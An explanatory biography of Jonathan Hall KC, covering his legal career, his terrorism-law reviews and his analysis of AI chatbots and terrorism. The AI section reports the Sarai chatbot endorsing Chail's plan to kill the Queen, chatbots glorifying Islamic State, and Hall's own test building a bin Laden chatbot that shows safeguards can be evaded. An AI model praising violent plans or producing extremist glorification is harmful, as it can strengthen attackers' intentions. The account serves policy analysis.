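# Jonathan Hall KC: barrister and UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2019 to 2026

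## Who is Jonathan Hall, and what did he do before 2019?

Jonathan Hall KC is a London barrister who served from 23 May 2019 to November 2026 as the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the outside lawyer who reports on how the country's terrorism law works in practice. From February 2024 he was also the first Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, a similar role covering the laws against espionage, sabotage and covert interference by foreign states. Rupert Jones took over both posts on 23 November 2026. Hall could still take some cases during his tenure, and according to *Jonathan Hall KC*, his profile on the website of his chambers, 6KBW College Hill, he intended to return to the bar full time that month.

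### The profession and the law

Barristers are lawyers in England and Wales who specialise in arguing cases in court. Most are self-employed and share premises and clerks in groups called chambers, or "sets", but they take cases independently, and two members of the same set may appear against each other. Solicitors and public bodies hire ("instruct") them case by case. Under the profession's "cab-rank rule", a self-employed barrister must normally accept a suitable case in his field whoever the client is, so his past clients are limited evidence of his opinions.

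King's Counsel (KC) is a rank for senior barristers who excel in advocacy. The title was Queen's Counsel (QC) until September 2022, and holders are informally called "silks", after their silk gowns. According to QC Appointments' *100 new Queen's Counsel appointed in 2013-14 competition* (2014), an independent panel collects confidential assessments from judges, fellow advocates and professional clients, interviews the best applicants and recommends candidates to the Lord Chancellor, who advises the monarch.

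The Terrorism Act 2000 and the Terrorism Act 2006, together the Terrorism Acts, contain the UK definition of terrorism and most terrorism offences. Terrorism is the use or threat of action that involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers someone else's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or seriously disrupts an electronic system. The action or threat must be meant to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it. It must also be meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If the action involves firearms or explosives, only the requirement to advance a cause applies.

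Several powers depend on that definition. Proscription is a ban that the Home Secretary can place on an organisation concerned in terrorism, and it makes belonging to the organisation or inviting support for it a crime. Schedule 7 to the 2000 Act lets officers at ports and borders stop and question travellers, without prior suspicion, to find out whether they appear to be involved in terrorism. A traveller who refuses to answer commits an offence. A Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measure (TPIM) is a set of restrictions that the Home Secretary places on a suspect whom the state can neither prosecute nor deport. The restrictions can include an electronic tag, a fixed address at night, or limits on phones and travel. TPIMs replaced control orders under a 2011 Act. Hall knew control orders well, because he had argued cases about them for the government.

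### From criminal trials to government work

Hall took a degree in English Language and Literature at Oxford. No reliable source gives his legal training, the date of his call to the bar or the Inn of Court (one of the four societies that admit barristers) that called him. Counsel's *Jonathan Hall*, an undated interview from about 2011, appears to be with him, since its subject matches him in name, appointments and type of work. It dates his start as a criminal barrister to 1994. He was then at 9-12 Bell Yard, a leading criminal chambers. His later chambers, 6KBW College Hill, also has its roots in criminal law.

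By the time of the interview he had largely stopped doing jury trials. He was on the Attorney General's Civil A Panel, the top list of junior barristers (those who are not yet silks) whom government departments use in civil cases. At some point before taking silk he was also a grade 4 prosecutor, the highest grade the Crown Prosecution Service gives to outside advocates. Most barristers do either criminal or civil work, but Hall explained that he did both because much interesting litigation begins where a prosecution has failed or the evidence rules one out. His examples were control orders and civil recovery, in which the state sues for property that it believes to be the proceeds of crime. Both let the state act against someone without a criminal conviction, as does much of the law he later reviewed.

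Hall told *Counsel* that the hardest part of panel work was working out how an argument might affect other government cases and wider policy. He mentioned *Al Rawi*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to allow closed hearings in civil claims for damages, and wondered how the ruling would affect other proceedings that depended on secret material. He had just dealt with such material as junior counsel for the Home Secretary and the Security Service (MI5) at the inquests into the London bombings of 7 July 2005. The job took a year of preparation for two weeks in court, and he said the difficulty was presenting MI5's account as effectively as possible without disclosing anything sensitive.

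Hall became a Queen's Counsel (QC) in 2014, as his chambers state. Oxford University's *Oxford Alumni recognised in Queen's Counsel Appointments* (2014) lists him among that year's new QCs, and the government's notice of his appointment as reviewer, *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation appointed* (2019), describes him as a QC of five years' standing. Counter Terror Business' *Jonathan Hall KC appointed Reviewer of State Threat Legislation* gives 2013, probably because the competition was named the 2013-14 round. Applications closed in April 2013 and the panel sent in its recommendations that December, but according to QC Appointments the 100 successful candidates, from 225 applicants, formally became QCs at a ceremony on 14 April 2014. Hall has also sat as a Recorder, a part-time judge of the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases.

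### Clients and cases

Hall's chambers, 6KBW College Hill, says he regularly defends Schedule 7's "no suspicion" powers in court, and lists among his cases *Beghal v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the leading domestic challenge to them. Sylvie Beghal had refused to answer most of the officers' questions at East Midlands Airport in 2011. The Supreme Court upheld the power in 2015, but in February 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found that the power as it stood in 2011 breached her right to respect for private life. The chambers' list does not say which side Hall represented, though the description of his practice suggests he acted for the state.

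Hall was lead counsel for the Metropolitan Police in the Undercover Policing Inquiry. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, announced the inquiry in March 2014, and its remit covers undercover operations by English and Welsh forces since 1968. The complaints before it concerned women who had discovered that their partners were serving undercover officers, officers who had built false identities from those of dead children, and others who had reported on the campaigns of families seeking justice.

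Much of the early argument was about secrecy. Hall appeared for the force in March 2018, when the inquiry heard applications for officers' anonymity, and again in the High Court in January 2019, when three participants challenged the chairman's decisions to withhold the cover names of former undercover officers. In *R (Da Silva & ors) v UCPI*, Mr Justice Supperstone (2019) said that the inquiry had to balance the need to allay public concern, chiefly through open proceedings, against the risk of harm to officers and damage to effective policing. Counter Terror Business reports that Hall was lead counsel for three years. If that period included both hearings, it would have run from about 2016 to about the time he became reviewer, but the exact dates are not public.

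Where Hall's client is known, it is usually a public authority, though his chambers' case list omits the client too often to calculate an exact proportion. He acted for the Metropolitan Police in the civil claims that followed the fatal police shooting of Mark Duggan. Six months after he took silk, he represented the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads on serious and organised crime, in a High Court claim to recover property (*National Crime Agency v Azam & Ors (No. 2)*, Mrs Justice Andrews, 2014). But in *Szalai v Hungary* (2019) he acted for prisoners in an appeal about prison conditions, and he told *Counsel* magazine that he had represented a mother who wanted the family court to lift a reporting injunction. He said he had enjoyed using the human rights arguments that opponents had often used against him, and would like more work of that kind.

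### The first Unexplained Wealth Order

The government's 2019 notice named one of those cases, which involved an Unexplained Wealth Order. This is a court order that requires a person to explain how they came to own a property. It is an investigative tool and does not itself confiscate anything. The power came into force on 31 January 2018. Four weeks later, Hall obtained the first order for the NCA at a hearing held without notice to the owner, who then applied to have the order discharged. In *National Crime Agency v Hajiyeva*, Mr Justice Supperstone (2018) gave the first ruling on how the power works.

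The High Court can make an order only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the person holds the property and that it is worth more than £50,000. There must be reasonable grounds to suspect that the person's known lawful income would not have been enough to buy it. The person must also be either a "politically exposed person" or someone reasonably suspected of being involved in serious crime or connected with someone who is. A politically exposed person is someone whom a state outside the UK and the European Economic Area has entrusted with a prominent public function, or a relative or close associate of such a person. If the person fails to answer without a reasonable excuse, the court in any later civil recovery claim will presume that the property came from unlawful conduct unless the owner proves otherwise.

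The respondent was Zamira Hajiyeva, called "Mrs A" in the judgment. Her husband, Jahangir Hajiyev, chaired Azerbaijan's largest bank from 2001 to 2015, and in 2016 a court there sentenced him to 15 years for offences including fraud and embezzlement. In 2009 a company in the British Virgin Islands paid £11.5 million for a house in Knightsbridge, and Mrs Hajiyeva had told the Home Office that she was the company's beneficial owner. The purchase required a deposit of at least £4 million, and a mortgage of over £7 million was paid off within about five years. According to letters from the bank, Mr Hajiyev's net pay was about $29,000 in 2001 and $71,000 in 2008, though he also received share dividends.

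Her counsel, James Lewis QC, attacked the order on eight grounds. He argued first that Mr Hajiyev was not politically exposed, because a state shareholding of between 50 and 61 per cent did not make the bank a "state-owned enterprise". He said the court should read the power strictly because it was intrusive. Hall replied that the words had their ordinary meaning and that any state shareholding was enough, even a minority one. The judge, Supperstone, found for the NCA on the narrower ground that the government had held a majority and had ultimate control, so he did not need to decide whether a minority shareholding was enough. Lewis also argued that the statute required proof that a state had itself entrusted the banker with his function. Supperstone accepted Hall's answer that Parliament had added the words only to exclude office-holders from the UK and the European Economic Area.

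Lewis had a stronger argument about the conviction. An expert on Azerbaijan's courts put the chances of a fair trial there at "effectively nil", and one of Mr Hajiyev's lawyers said the judges had refused all 30 applications to call defence witnesses. Supperstone held that the NCA could still rely on the conviction at the investigative stage. It did not rest on torture or a confession, and other evidence gave the allegations some support. Three Harrods loyalty cards in Mrs Hajiyeva's name recorded spending of £16.3 million over ten years, some of it on 35 payment cards issued by her husband's bank. Supperstone added that the income test was met without the conviction, which leaves open how much weight an unfair foreign conviction could carry in a case with little other evidence.

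Mrs Hajiyeva also claimed the privilege against self-incrimination, the right to withhold answers that might expose her or her husband to prosecution. The judge rejected the claim because the privilege covers only offences under UK law and he saw no real risk of a prosecution in Britain. He also reasoned that Parliament must have meant to set the privilege aside, since the power would be nearly useless if people could decline to answer. On this last point he drew on *Beghal*, where the Supreme Court had reasoned the same way about questioning under Schedule 7. The judge also accepted Hall's argument that the Fraud Act 2006 removed the privilege on these facts. But Hall conceded that a risk of prosecution, even abroad, could still count when a court decided whether to make an order.

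All eight grounds failed. Burnett, Davis and Simon (2020) dismissed her appeal in *Hajiyeva v National Crime Agency*, in which Hall again appeared for the NCA. That December, the Supreme Court refused her permission to appeal further (WiredGov, *Supreme court refuses appeal against Unexplained Wealth Order*, 2020).

The orders had only required information, so the agency still had to sue for the property. In June 2023 it sued for the house and a Berkshire golf club covered by a second order. The respondents agreed to the final order, according to 3VB's *Tom Rainsbury acts in successful High Court proceedings against the first target*, a notice from the chambers of another of the NCA's barristers. Macfarlanes' *NCA forfeiture success* dates the order to 1 August 2024 and puts the forfeiture at 70 per cent of the value of both properties. The court concluded that the purchases were the result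 of crime but made no finding on whether Mrs Hajiyeva knew of or took part in them, according to *Jonathan Hall K.C. and Leila Gaafar represent the NCA*, a notice from Hall's own chambers, 6KBW College Hill. Because the parties settled, the NCA's tracing of the money was never tested at a contested trial. Hall was still one of the agency's barristers, five years into his part-time post as Independent Reviewer.

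## What does the Independent Reviewer do, and how did Hall use the post?

The Independent Reviewer can recommend changes to the Terrorism Acts but cannot impose them. Section 36 of the 2006 Act requires the Home Secretary to appoint someone to review the legislation every year, and to lay the reviewer's reports before Parliament. In an article for Counsel magazine in about 2023, Hall called the reviewer "a gadfly on the hide of the beast, and beholden to no one", and pointed out that the statute gives the reviewer no powers, staff or premises.

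### How the post works

The role goes back to 1978, when Lord Shackleton reviewed emergency terrorism laws. A line of reviewers without statutory backing followed him. The first statutory appointment came in 2005, and Hall's predecessors since then were Lord Carlile, Lord Anderson and Max Hill.

The reviewer sees secret material and questions the officials and police who work with it, but this access rests on custom. Australia's equivalent, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, has statutory powers to compel disclosure. In a 2022 debate with Hall, the former Monitor James Renwick argued for the Australian model, citing those powers and the government's duty to publish the Monitor's reports within 14 days. Hall disagreed about the powers, because he thought a British government that withheld material would face a strong reaction from Parliament and the press. He also thought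 that if the powers were written down, ministers might be tempted to narrow the job, and officials might refuse anything the reviewer had not formally demanded. He noted that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had statutory powers and still complained of poor cooperation from the intelligence agencies.

Hall found the 14-day rule harder to answer. He usually gave the Home Secretary a draft each November for security and fact checks. The Home Secretary must then lay the report before Parliament "as soon as" satisfied that doing so will not prejudice criminal proceedings. When Hall wrote for *Counsel*, the process took three or four months, and he saw some benefit in giving officials time to get used to his proposals. The delays then grew. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) regretted that his report on 2022 had not come out until November 2024, and his report on 2023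 until July 2025. If he delivered both drafts at his usual time, the first took about a year and the second about eight months. The 2024 general election may explain part of the first delay, but custom gave him no remedy for either.

The government also publishes a reply. Cooper (2024), then Home Secretary, laid the report on 2022 and her reply before Parliament on the same day. The reply to the report on 2023 came in December 2025, five months after the report was published and nearly two years after the end of 2023.

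Max Hill left the post in October 2018 to become Director of Public Prosecutions, and the government did not announce Hall as his successor until May 2019. During the gap Sajid Javid, then Home Secretary, removed the British citizenship of Shamima Begum, who had left London as a schoolgirl to join Islamic State. *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy* (Lander, 2019) reported that critics worried about the lack of oversight. A reviewer could not have stopped the decision, though, and the power to remove citizenship is not in the Terrorism Acts. Hall's second term ran from 23 May 2022 to 22 May 2025, according to *Reappointment of Jonathan Hall QC as Independent Reviewer* (2022). The Home Office then extended both his terrorism post and his newer state threats post by 18 months, to November 2026.

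### Hall's working method

Hall did the job part-time, mainly from his chambers, and used office space in the Home Office when he needed it. He argued in *Counsel* that practising at the bar reminded a reviewer that he was an outsider, however many government secrets he knew. But his known cases in those years included work for the National Crime Agency.

Hall did much of his reviewing by observing officials at work. He wrote that Schedule 7 was virtually impossible to understand without "trudging ports" and sitting with the officers who used it. From 2019 he also attended almost all the meetings of the Proscription Review Group, the Home Office-chaired body that advises on bans. The group considers whether an organisation is concerned in terrorism and whether a ban would be in the public interest. Hall said its level of internal challenge impressed him.

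Statistics and press reports of controversial cases also prompted his inquiries. For his report on 2024, he examined the only case that year in which police had delayed a suspect's access to a solicitor, and was satisfied with what he found. He was still pressing for answers about the ethnicity of people detained under Schedule 7. He generally found that police and ministers used their exceptional powers with care. He was less comfortable with the courts, which only lightly question the factual basis of the government's national security assessments. This weakens judicial oversight of TPIMs and other measures.

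The post already had a website and a media profile when Hall took it, and he made heavy use of both. He gave interviews to newspapers and broadcasters and took calls on phone-ins, reasoning that "you do not understand something if you cannot explain it". He also began publishing notes on Bills before Parliament. He admitted that this was not strictly reviewing legislation, but said that few parliamentarians knew the subject and that Parliament sometimes had to debate new powers in a hurry after an attack.

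### Recommendations accepted and refused

In his report on 2021, Hall recommended that ministers consider a "child violence diversion order", at a time when more children were entering the criminal justice system for terrorism-related offences. The government later took up the idea by including Youth Diversion Orders in its Crime and Policing Bill. The orders are meant to offer an alternative way of dealing with people aged 21 and under in terrorism-related cases while protecting the public. The Bill was still before Parliament in December 2025. In *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026), the Home Office credited Hall with helping to shape the orders and described them as "introduced", which leaves unclear whether they are in force.

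He had no such success with legal aid for people under TPIMs. Every TPIM leads automatically to a High Court hearing, at which the suspect can challenge both the decision to impose it and the individual restrictions. Suspects get legal aid for these cases only if they pass the Legal Aid Agency's tests of their means and the merits of their case. Hall recommended that the Home Office stop issuing new TPIMs unless funding was confirmed in advance. Mahmood (2025), then Home Secretary, refused in *Response to the 2023 annual report on the operation of the terrorism acts*, saying that TPIMs had to respond to operational needs and could not wait for decisions about legal aid. She called the automatic hearing an important safeguard, though it is a weak one for a suspect who has no lawyer. She offered only an internal review of past funding decisions.

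This was the only outright refusal among the ten recommendations in Hall's report on 2023. Mahmood accepted seven, including one on artificial intelligence, and partly accepted two.

The tally slightly overstates his influence, since several acceptances committed the government to very little. Hall wanted ministers to be able to issue general licences under the Terrorism Act 2000, so that aid agencies could work in conflict zones without risking prosecution for financing terrorism, but the proposal Mahmood accepted was that she discuss the problem with the Chancellor and the Foreign Secretary. She also agreed to explore new guidance on the use of X-rays in Schedule 7 examinations, and to consider safeguards for phones that officers keep.

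The Crime and Policing Bill would let the authorities treat some people convicted of ordinary crimes years ago as terrorist-connected offenders after their release. Hall thought a judge should decide who fell into that group. Mahmood agreed to this where the consequence was a duty to give the police personal details or exposure to certain police powers, but ministers kept the decision where the consequence was a polygraph test.

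The same Bill contained several of his older recommendations. It extended to prisons the offence of displaying articles that suggest support for a banned group, widened police powers to seize such articles, and denied more terrorism defendants a defence available to victims of modern slavery. These changes all gave the state more power, whereas the halt to new TPIMs would have limited it. One letter is too little evidence to prove that ministers preferred advice that increased state power, but it is a reason not to judge the reviewer's influence only by how many recommendations were accepted.

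### Protest and terrorism law

Hall repeatedly advised against widening terrorism law. After the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, large pro-Palestinian marches led Downing Street to consider tightening the law against glorifying terrorism. Hall sent the Home Office a 15-page paper opposing the change. According to The Independent's *Adviser urges Rishi Sunak not to change law against glorifying terrorism*, he warned that the change would do the police "no favours" and cause "excessive damage" to free speech. He added that a law written for one set of protests could cause problems when the police applied it to others.

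Hall took a similar position after Axel Rudakubana murdered children at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. The authorities did not classify the attack as terrorism, though it shared features with recent terrorist cases, such as online inspiration and violence for its own sake. In an urgent report, Hall concluded that the existing legislation was adequate for such complex cases. He expected Parliament to consider new measures, outside terrorism law, against people fixated on violence.

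His view of the marches themselves changed. He explained why in *The Lessons of Bondi Beach* (2026), a lecture to the think tank Policy Exchange a month after gunmen killed Jews at the Australian beach. In 2023 he had thought free speech and protest too important to restrict. He began to doubt this when protesters kept using the red triangle that marks Israeli targets in Hamas propaganda. His doubts grew in October 2025, when a pro-Palestinian protest was held at Liverpool Street station hours after a terrorist attack on the Heaton Park synagogue.

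Hall still thought terrorism law was the wrong tool for most protest cases. He wanted the police to enforce the Public Order Act 1986, which already prohibits stirring up hatred on grounds including nationality and citizenship, and he said serious disorder should not be the only basis for restricting marches. UK Human Rights Blog's *The normalisation of hate* (2026) called the lecture important and nuanced. Hall's argument is weakest on causation. He accepted that most people who hear violent chants reject them, and he relied on a precautionary principle, which favours acting before harm occurs, rather than on evidence that a march had led to an attack.

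In April 2026, after a man stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, north London, Hall went further, telling Times Radio that "we may have reached a point where we need to have a moratorium" on pro-Palestine marches. He said it was impossible at that time for the marches not to contain some antisemitic or demonising language. Middle East Eye's *UK terror watchdog urges 'moratorium' on pro-Palestine marches* also carried a response from the Stop the War coalition, which condemned the stabbings but said it was wrong to connect them with marches that many Jewish people attended. The police said the suspect had a history of serious violence and mental health issues, and linked the stabbings to an altercation elsewhere in London a few hours earlier. Their reported statements did not connect him with the marches. Index on Censorship, in *Banning pro-Palestine protest in the UK is no solution to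 antisemitism* (2026), accepted that some marchers had expressed antisemitism but argued that the right to protest also needed protection.

His position on Palestine Action was also mixed. The government proscribed the direct-action group in July 2025, after it claimed responsibility for an alleged £7 million of damage to aircraft at an RAF base. Hall defended the decision in the *Observer* that August, describing the group's members as "serious saboteurs who have given up on parliamentary democracy" (quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Government advisor on terrorism backs proscription of Palestine Action*, 2025). In the annual report published in April 2026, he examined the part of the terrorism definition that covers "serious damage to property", but left the details of the ban to his next report because court cases were under way.

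No court had settled what those words meant. In ordinary criminal law, damage includes putting water-soluble paint on a pavement, so under a broad reading, protesters who deface a bridge could count as terrorists. "Serious" might refer to the cost of repair, to lost business or to danger to life. Hall still thought it "unthinkable" to remove property damage from the definition. Bombing an empty school or cutting a city's electricity could terrify the public and put undemocratic pressure on a government, and attacks on property can endanger guards and rescuers. He suggested that if Parliament wanted to narrow the definition, it could require a risk to life, a minimum level of damage, a violent method or a link to national security. It could also exempt protests that endanger nobody.

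Hall found a related problem in the offence of displaying an article that arouses reasonable suspicion of support for a banned group. The prosecution need not prove any intent, so the police might arrest someone whose placard only objected to the ban. He called this troubling because people must be free to disagree publicly with a Home Secretary's decision. He tentatively suggested that officers must suspect the person of supporting the group, rather than just find the placard supportive. He also suggested that suspicion is harder to justify when many people object to a ban. He conceded that this might be "semantics".

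By then the High Court had ruled the ban unlawful and the government was appealing. The Supreme Court was due to hear the case in the first week of November 2026, according to *Arrested at 94* (Khan, 2026).

### The dispute over his independence

Owen Jones (2026) questioned Hall's independence and impartiality in *The UK's Terror Watchdog Wanted to Ban Palestine Demos*, published on the news site *Zeteo UK* four days before Hall's successor took over. According to Jones, Hall wanted pro-Palestinian marches banned, had backed the proscription of Palestine Action and had said that human rights groups put up with violence. Jones also reported dealings between Hall and Israeli organisations. The claim in an introductory line that Hall had "overseen a crackdown on the right to protest" overstates his role, since a reviewer cannot ban a group, stop a march or charge anyone.

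Jones's other claims are more accurate. "Ban" is stronger than Hall's hedged call for a moratorium, though a moratorium would have stopped the marches while it lasted. Hall did defend the proscription of Palestine Action before he had formally reviewed it. It is fair to criticise him for this, even though he later set out the weaknesses in the law behind it.

Hall made the remark about human rights organisations in July 2026, at the launch of a report on the foreign funding of anti-Israel protest. The report was by NGO Monitor, which investigates the funding of campaign groups. *Leading charities 'scrambled' by Gaza warns anti-terror tsar Jonathan Hall* (Prinsley, 2026) quoted him at length. Hall complained that charities traditionally concerned with civil liberties had been "sucked into" activism. He compared this with Palestine Action, where "people on the whole get their brains scrambled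 by Gaza" and so tolerate violence they would not accept from the extreme right. Jones's summary is therefore reasonable, although Hall's words about violence referred to people in general. Hall also warned at the event against reaching too quickly for sweeping new powers.

He also said there that he "barely" engaged with these charities. Three months earlier, his annual report had described frequent meetings with non-governmental organisations. The two statements may refer to different groups. But a reviewer who constantly sees officials depends on outside critics for the opposing case, and Hall had lost touch with some of the most obvious ones.

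Hall's contacts with Israel go back to his first year in the post. The Jerusalem Post's *UK counter-terror official*, apparently from late 2019, reported that he had spoken at an Israel Democracy Institute conference on how to define a terrorist and had met government officials. He expressed interest in Israel's new terrorism law, which he said gave "huge discretion" to the security services and prosecutors. Such a visit is not improper in itself. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *About me* page explains that the reviewer may take evidence abroad where it helps a review. In September 2026 the MP Jeremy Corbyn asked the Foreign Office to list the countries it had helped the reviewer visit since 2019. The minister, Uma Kumaran, named none and replied that the reviewer dealt with other countries independently of the government (Corbyn and Kumaran (2026), in *Independent Reviewer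 of Terrorism Legislation*).

The evidence is more favourable to Hall on his independence from ministers. He opposed Downing Street's plans in 2023 and urged a halt to new TPIMs. He also doubted the case for "Martyn's Law", a 2025 Act that requires many venues and events to prepare for terrorist attacks. This does not answer the charge that he is partial about Palestine, because a reviewer can resist ministers and still favour one side in a public controversy. Hall does not appear to have replied publicly to Jones. Lownie (2026), in *UK terror watchdog*, reported that Hall had told the Battle of Ideas festival in London in October 2026 that he was now "less tolerant of free speech" than perhaps many of his audience.

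## How did artificial intelligence enter a brief on terrorism law?

Hall came to artificial intelligence through his work on the internet, the theme of his annual report on 2021. Police arrested 42 children for terrorism in 2023, and in *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024), a speech in London, he said he was confident that every arrest was connected in some way to what the child had encountered online. In *Online Content or Online Emotion* (2026), a speech in Manchester, he described a young prisoner whose story, if true, began with an ordinary political item on a social media platform. The platform's algorithm then showed the child increasingly extreme material. The child messaged some of the people who had posted it, was invited to an extremist website within days, and later began planning attacks.

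The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Hall another reason to take an interest in AI. It requires social media platforms and search services to deal with illegal material, including "terrorism content", and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Parliament defined terrorism content by reference to offences in terrorism legislation. Hall (2025) pointed out in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that if those offences do not fit material produced by AI, the duties on online services may not cover it either.

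### Early warnings

By June 2023 Hall was warning in the press that extremists could use chatbots to manipulate young people. The National's *AI poses security threat, says UK counter terrorism advisor* (2023) reported that he wanted developers to abandon their "tech utopian" outlook. The news site OODA Loop quoted what appear to be the same comments, in which he said developers needed "some horrible little 15-year-old neo-Nazi in the room" to work out how people would misuse their products.

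Hall got a real example that October, when a judge at the Central Criminal Court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had poor mental health, to nine years in prison for treason. Chail had taken a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had also been talking to Sarai, a chatbot trained as a virtual girlfriend. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise" and praised his training. Because Chail brought up the plan himself in that exchange, the case is better evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an intention than that it can create one.

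Around the turn of the year Hall tried some chatbots on Character.ai, a platform where users build chatbots with their own personalities. He posed as an ordinary member of the public, according to Silicon Scotland, and found that one chatbot "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State". He also built an Osama bin Laden chatbot, which he found very easy. The test showed that such chatbots were readily available, but not that they radicalised anyone. Hall later wrote that their output depended overwhelmingly on the user's questions, and that a bin Laden chatbot would also provide a recipe for lemon sponge.

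He described the experiment in the *Daily Telegraph* on 1 January 2024 and called for new laws. He wrote that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what a chatbot said. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* also quoted him calling the Online Safety Act "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI", meaning AI that produces new text, images or sound in response to a user's request.

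In his London speech in October 2024, Hall made a broader argument about regulation. Terrorists have used cars to kill people, but the public accepts cars because strict rules apply to both manufacturers and drivers. The internet developed with few such rules, and Hall thought this had led to moral panic. He expected AI to resemble both. A few large companies build the most powerful models, and he believed that, like car manufacturers, they accepted the need for product safety. But smaller firms and ordinary users can remove or get around the safeguards, and Hall suspected that no regulation of the large developers could have stopped him making his bin Laden chatbot. He called a ban or freeze on the technology "unthinkable" and wanted governments to set standards early and be ready to pass new laws quickly.

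### The search for a responsible person

Hall made AI the focus of his report on 2023 and included a long annex on generative AI. He seems to have finished the annex in late 2024, months before the government published the report. He identified seven kinds of potential harm: faster production of propaganda, new forms of propaganda, chatbot radicalisation, help with planning attacks, new methods of attack, evasion of content moderation, and "social degradation", meaning disinformation that leaves society more hostile and divided. He thought social degradation might eventually have the greatest impact, but considered its link to terrorism too indirect for terrorism law to deal with.

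Chatbot radicalisation, Hall's term for a person being drawn towards terrorism by talking to a chatbot, was the hardest legal problem. He compared generative AI to a "wicked child" that can do harm but is too young to be criminally responsible. The law must therefore decide which of the many people who contribute to an AI system to hold responsible. Hall thought that suppliers of computing power and makers of general-purpose models, much like knife manufacturers, were too remote from any attack to be liable as terrorists. He saw a stronger case for liability against people who trained a model specifically to produce terrorist material, or who supplied data tailored to that purpose.

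Existing law would rarely reach even them. Suppose a man talks alone with a chatbot that praises terrorist attacks and urges him to commit one. Because the chatbot is not a person, it commits no crime, and the man commits none by encouraging it. He also does not commit what Hall calls a documentary offence, a terrorism offence of publishing or sharing words or images, because no other person receives anything. Terrorism law restricts this "closed loop" only if the man starts preparing an attack or obtains instructional material.

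The chatbot's maker is also hard to prosecute. He cannot know exactly what it will say, because its output is unpredictable and he does not know what users will ask. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it a crime to encourage or assist an offence, even if nobody goes on to commit it. But the user in a closed loop commits no offence by talking, so the maker has no offence to assist. Hall concluded that this would be true even if the maker had designed the chatbot specifically to radicalise lonely people.

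If a chatbot posts on a public platform, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person who prompted it could predict what it would say. Under the Online Safety Act's rule for bots, the relevant state of mind is that of the person who "may be assumed to control the bot". The Act does not define control, and Hall found that Ofcom's draft guidance treated bots as simple tools for posting pre-programmed messages.

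Hall also considered whether a developer could be liable for failing to add safeguards. English law can require a person who has created a danger to counteract it, a principle from a case about a fire started by a dropped cigarette. No court had applied it to a tool that produces speech, and he thought it highly doubtful that one would.

### Attack planning

Hall found the law on attack planning adequate. The main offences depend on a person's intentions, or on how useful information would be to a terrorist, so they can apply even when a conversation with a chatbot is private. Someone who uses AI intending to commit an attack is already guilty of preparing for terrorism. So is a developer who builds a model to help others carry out attacks. Even without that intention, a person can commit an offence by collecting information that is by its nature useful to terrorists, and Hall thought such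 information could include a model specially adapted to provide it.

Hall did find one small gap in the law. The offences of receiving terrorist training depend on a person providing the training, so they would not cover someone who taught himself with an ordinary chatbot. If he intended an attack, however, the preparation offence would apply.

Hall considered it an open question how much practical help AI could give an attacker. He cited a 2023 study for the research institute RAND by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which found no statistically significant difference in feasibility between biological attack plans made with and without language models. The models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. Hall did not discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy and are now widely used.

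### A tools-based offence

To close the gap on chatbots, Hall suggested an offence based on the program itself. A tools-based offence punishes people for making, supplying or possessing an article designed for wrongdoing, and prosecutors need not prove a link to a later user's crime. His model was section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a hacking tool intending it to be used for a computer crime. The police can act before the maker has passed the tool to anyone. Similar offences cover articles for use in fraud.

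Hall struggled to define the most obvious offence, a ban on "terrorist chatbots". If it covered anyone who intended a program to generate statements encouraging terrorism, it could catch a satirist who was experimenting. It could also catch the developer of a general-purpose model, because a developer with millions of users may be virtually certain that someone will generate terrorist material, and criminal law can treat virtual certainty as intention.

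Limiting the offence to programs specially designed to produce terrorist statements would protect such developers. But much terrorist propaganda, including many pictures of atrocities, is not illegal under terrorism law. Hall foresaw "immense difficulties" in proving that someone had designed a chatbot to produce the narrow range of material that is illegal.

He therefore preferred to target programs designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexual orientation, which he thought would cover most terrorist propaganda. Unless offenders needed special management, this would also avoid treating them as terrorists, who face stricter release rules and monitoring. In his formal recommendation he was more cautious, asking the government only to "consider" legislating against creating or possessing programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, and he did not mention sexual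 orientation.

The proposal only partly addresses chatbot radicalisation. Nothing in Hall's account suggests that anyone designed Sarai to stir up hatred, so the offence would probably not have applied to its makers. It also would not cover a chatbot built to encourage anti-government violence unrelated to race or religion. Hall expected most propagandists to use powerful general-purpose models instead of building their own. The offence would mainly apply to people who deliberately built extremist chatbots, and Hall knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation.

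### Hall's doubts

Hall himself set out much of the case against new legislation. Chail's was the only case he knew of in the world in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. He saw "little evidence that new laws are needed to address an existing problem". The makers of a terrorist chatbot might be untraceable or abroad, and anyone running a network of them in Britain would probably be committing other terrorism offences. A new crime might also drive AI developers away from the UK, or soon be out of date.

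Free speech was another concern. The law does not generally hold speakers responsible for what their audience does. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper in Finsbury Park in 2017, had been obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, but the BBC had no legal duty to consider that a viewer might react that way. Hall accepted that text written by a machine may have less intrinsic value than human speech, but added that AI could also help people with poor literacy to express themselves. In his London speech he had acknowledged that he was assuming, without proof, that terrorist words and images cause harm in the real world. He thought attacks inspired by footage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings supported the assumption.

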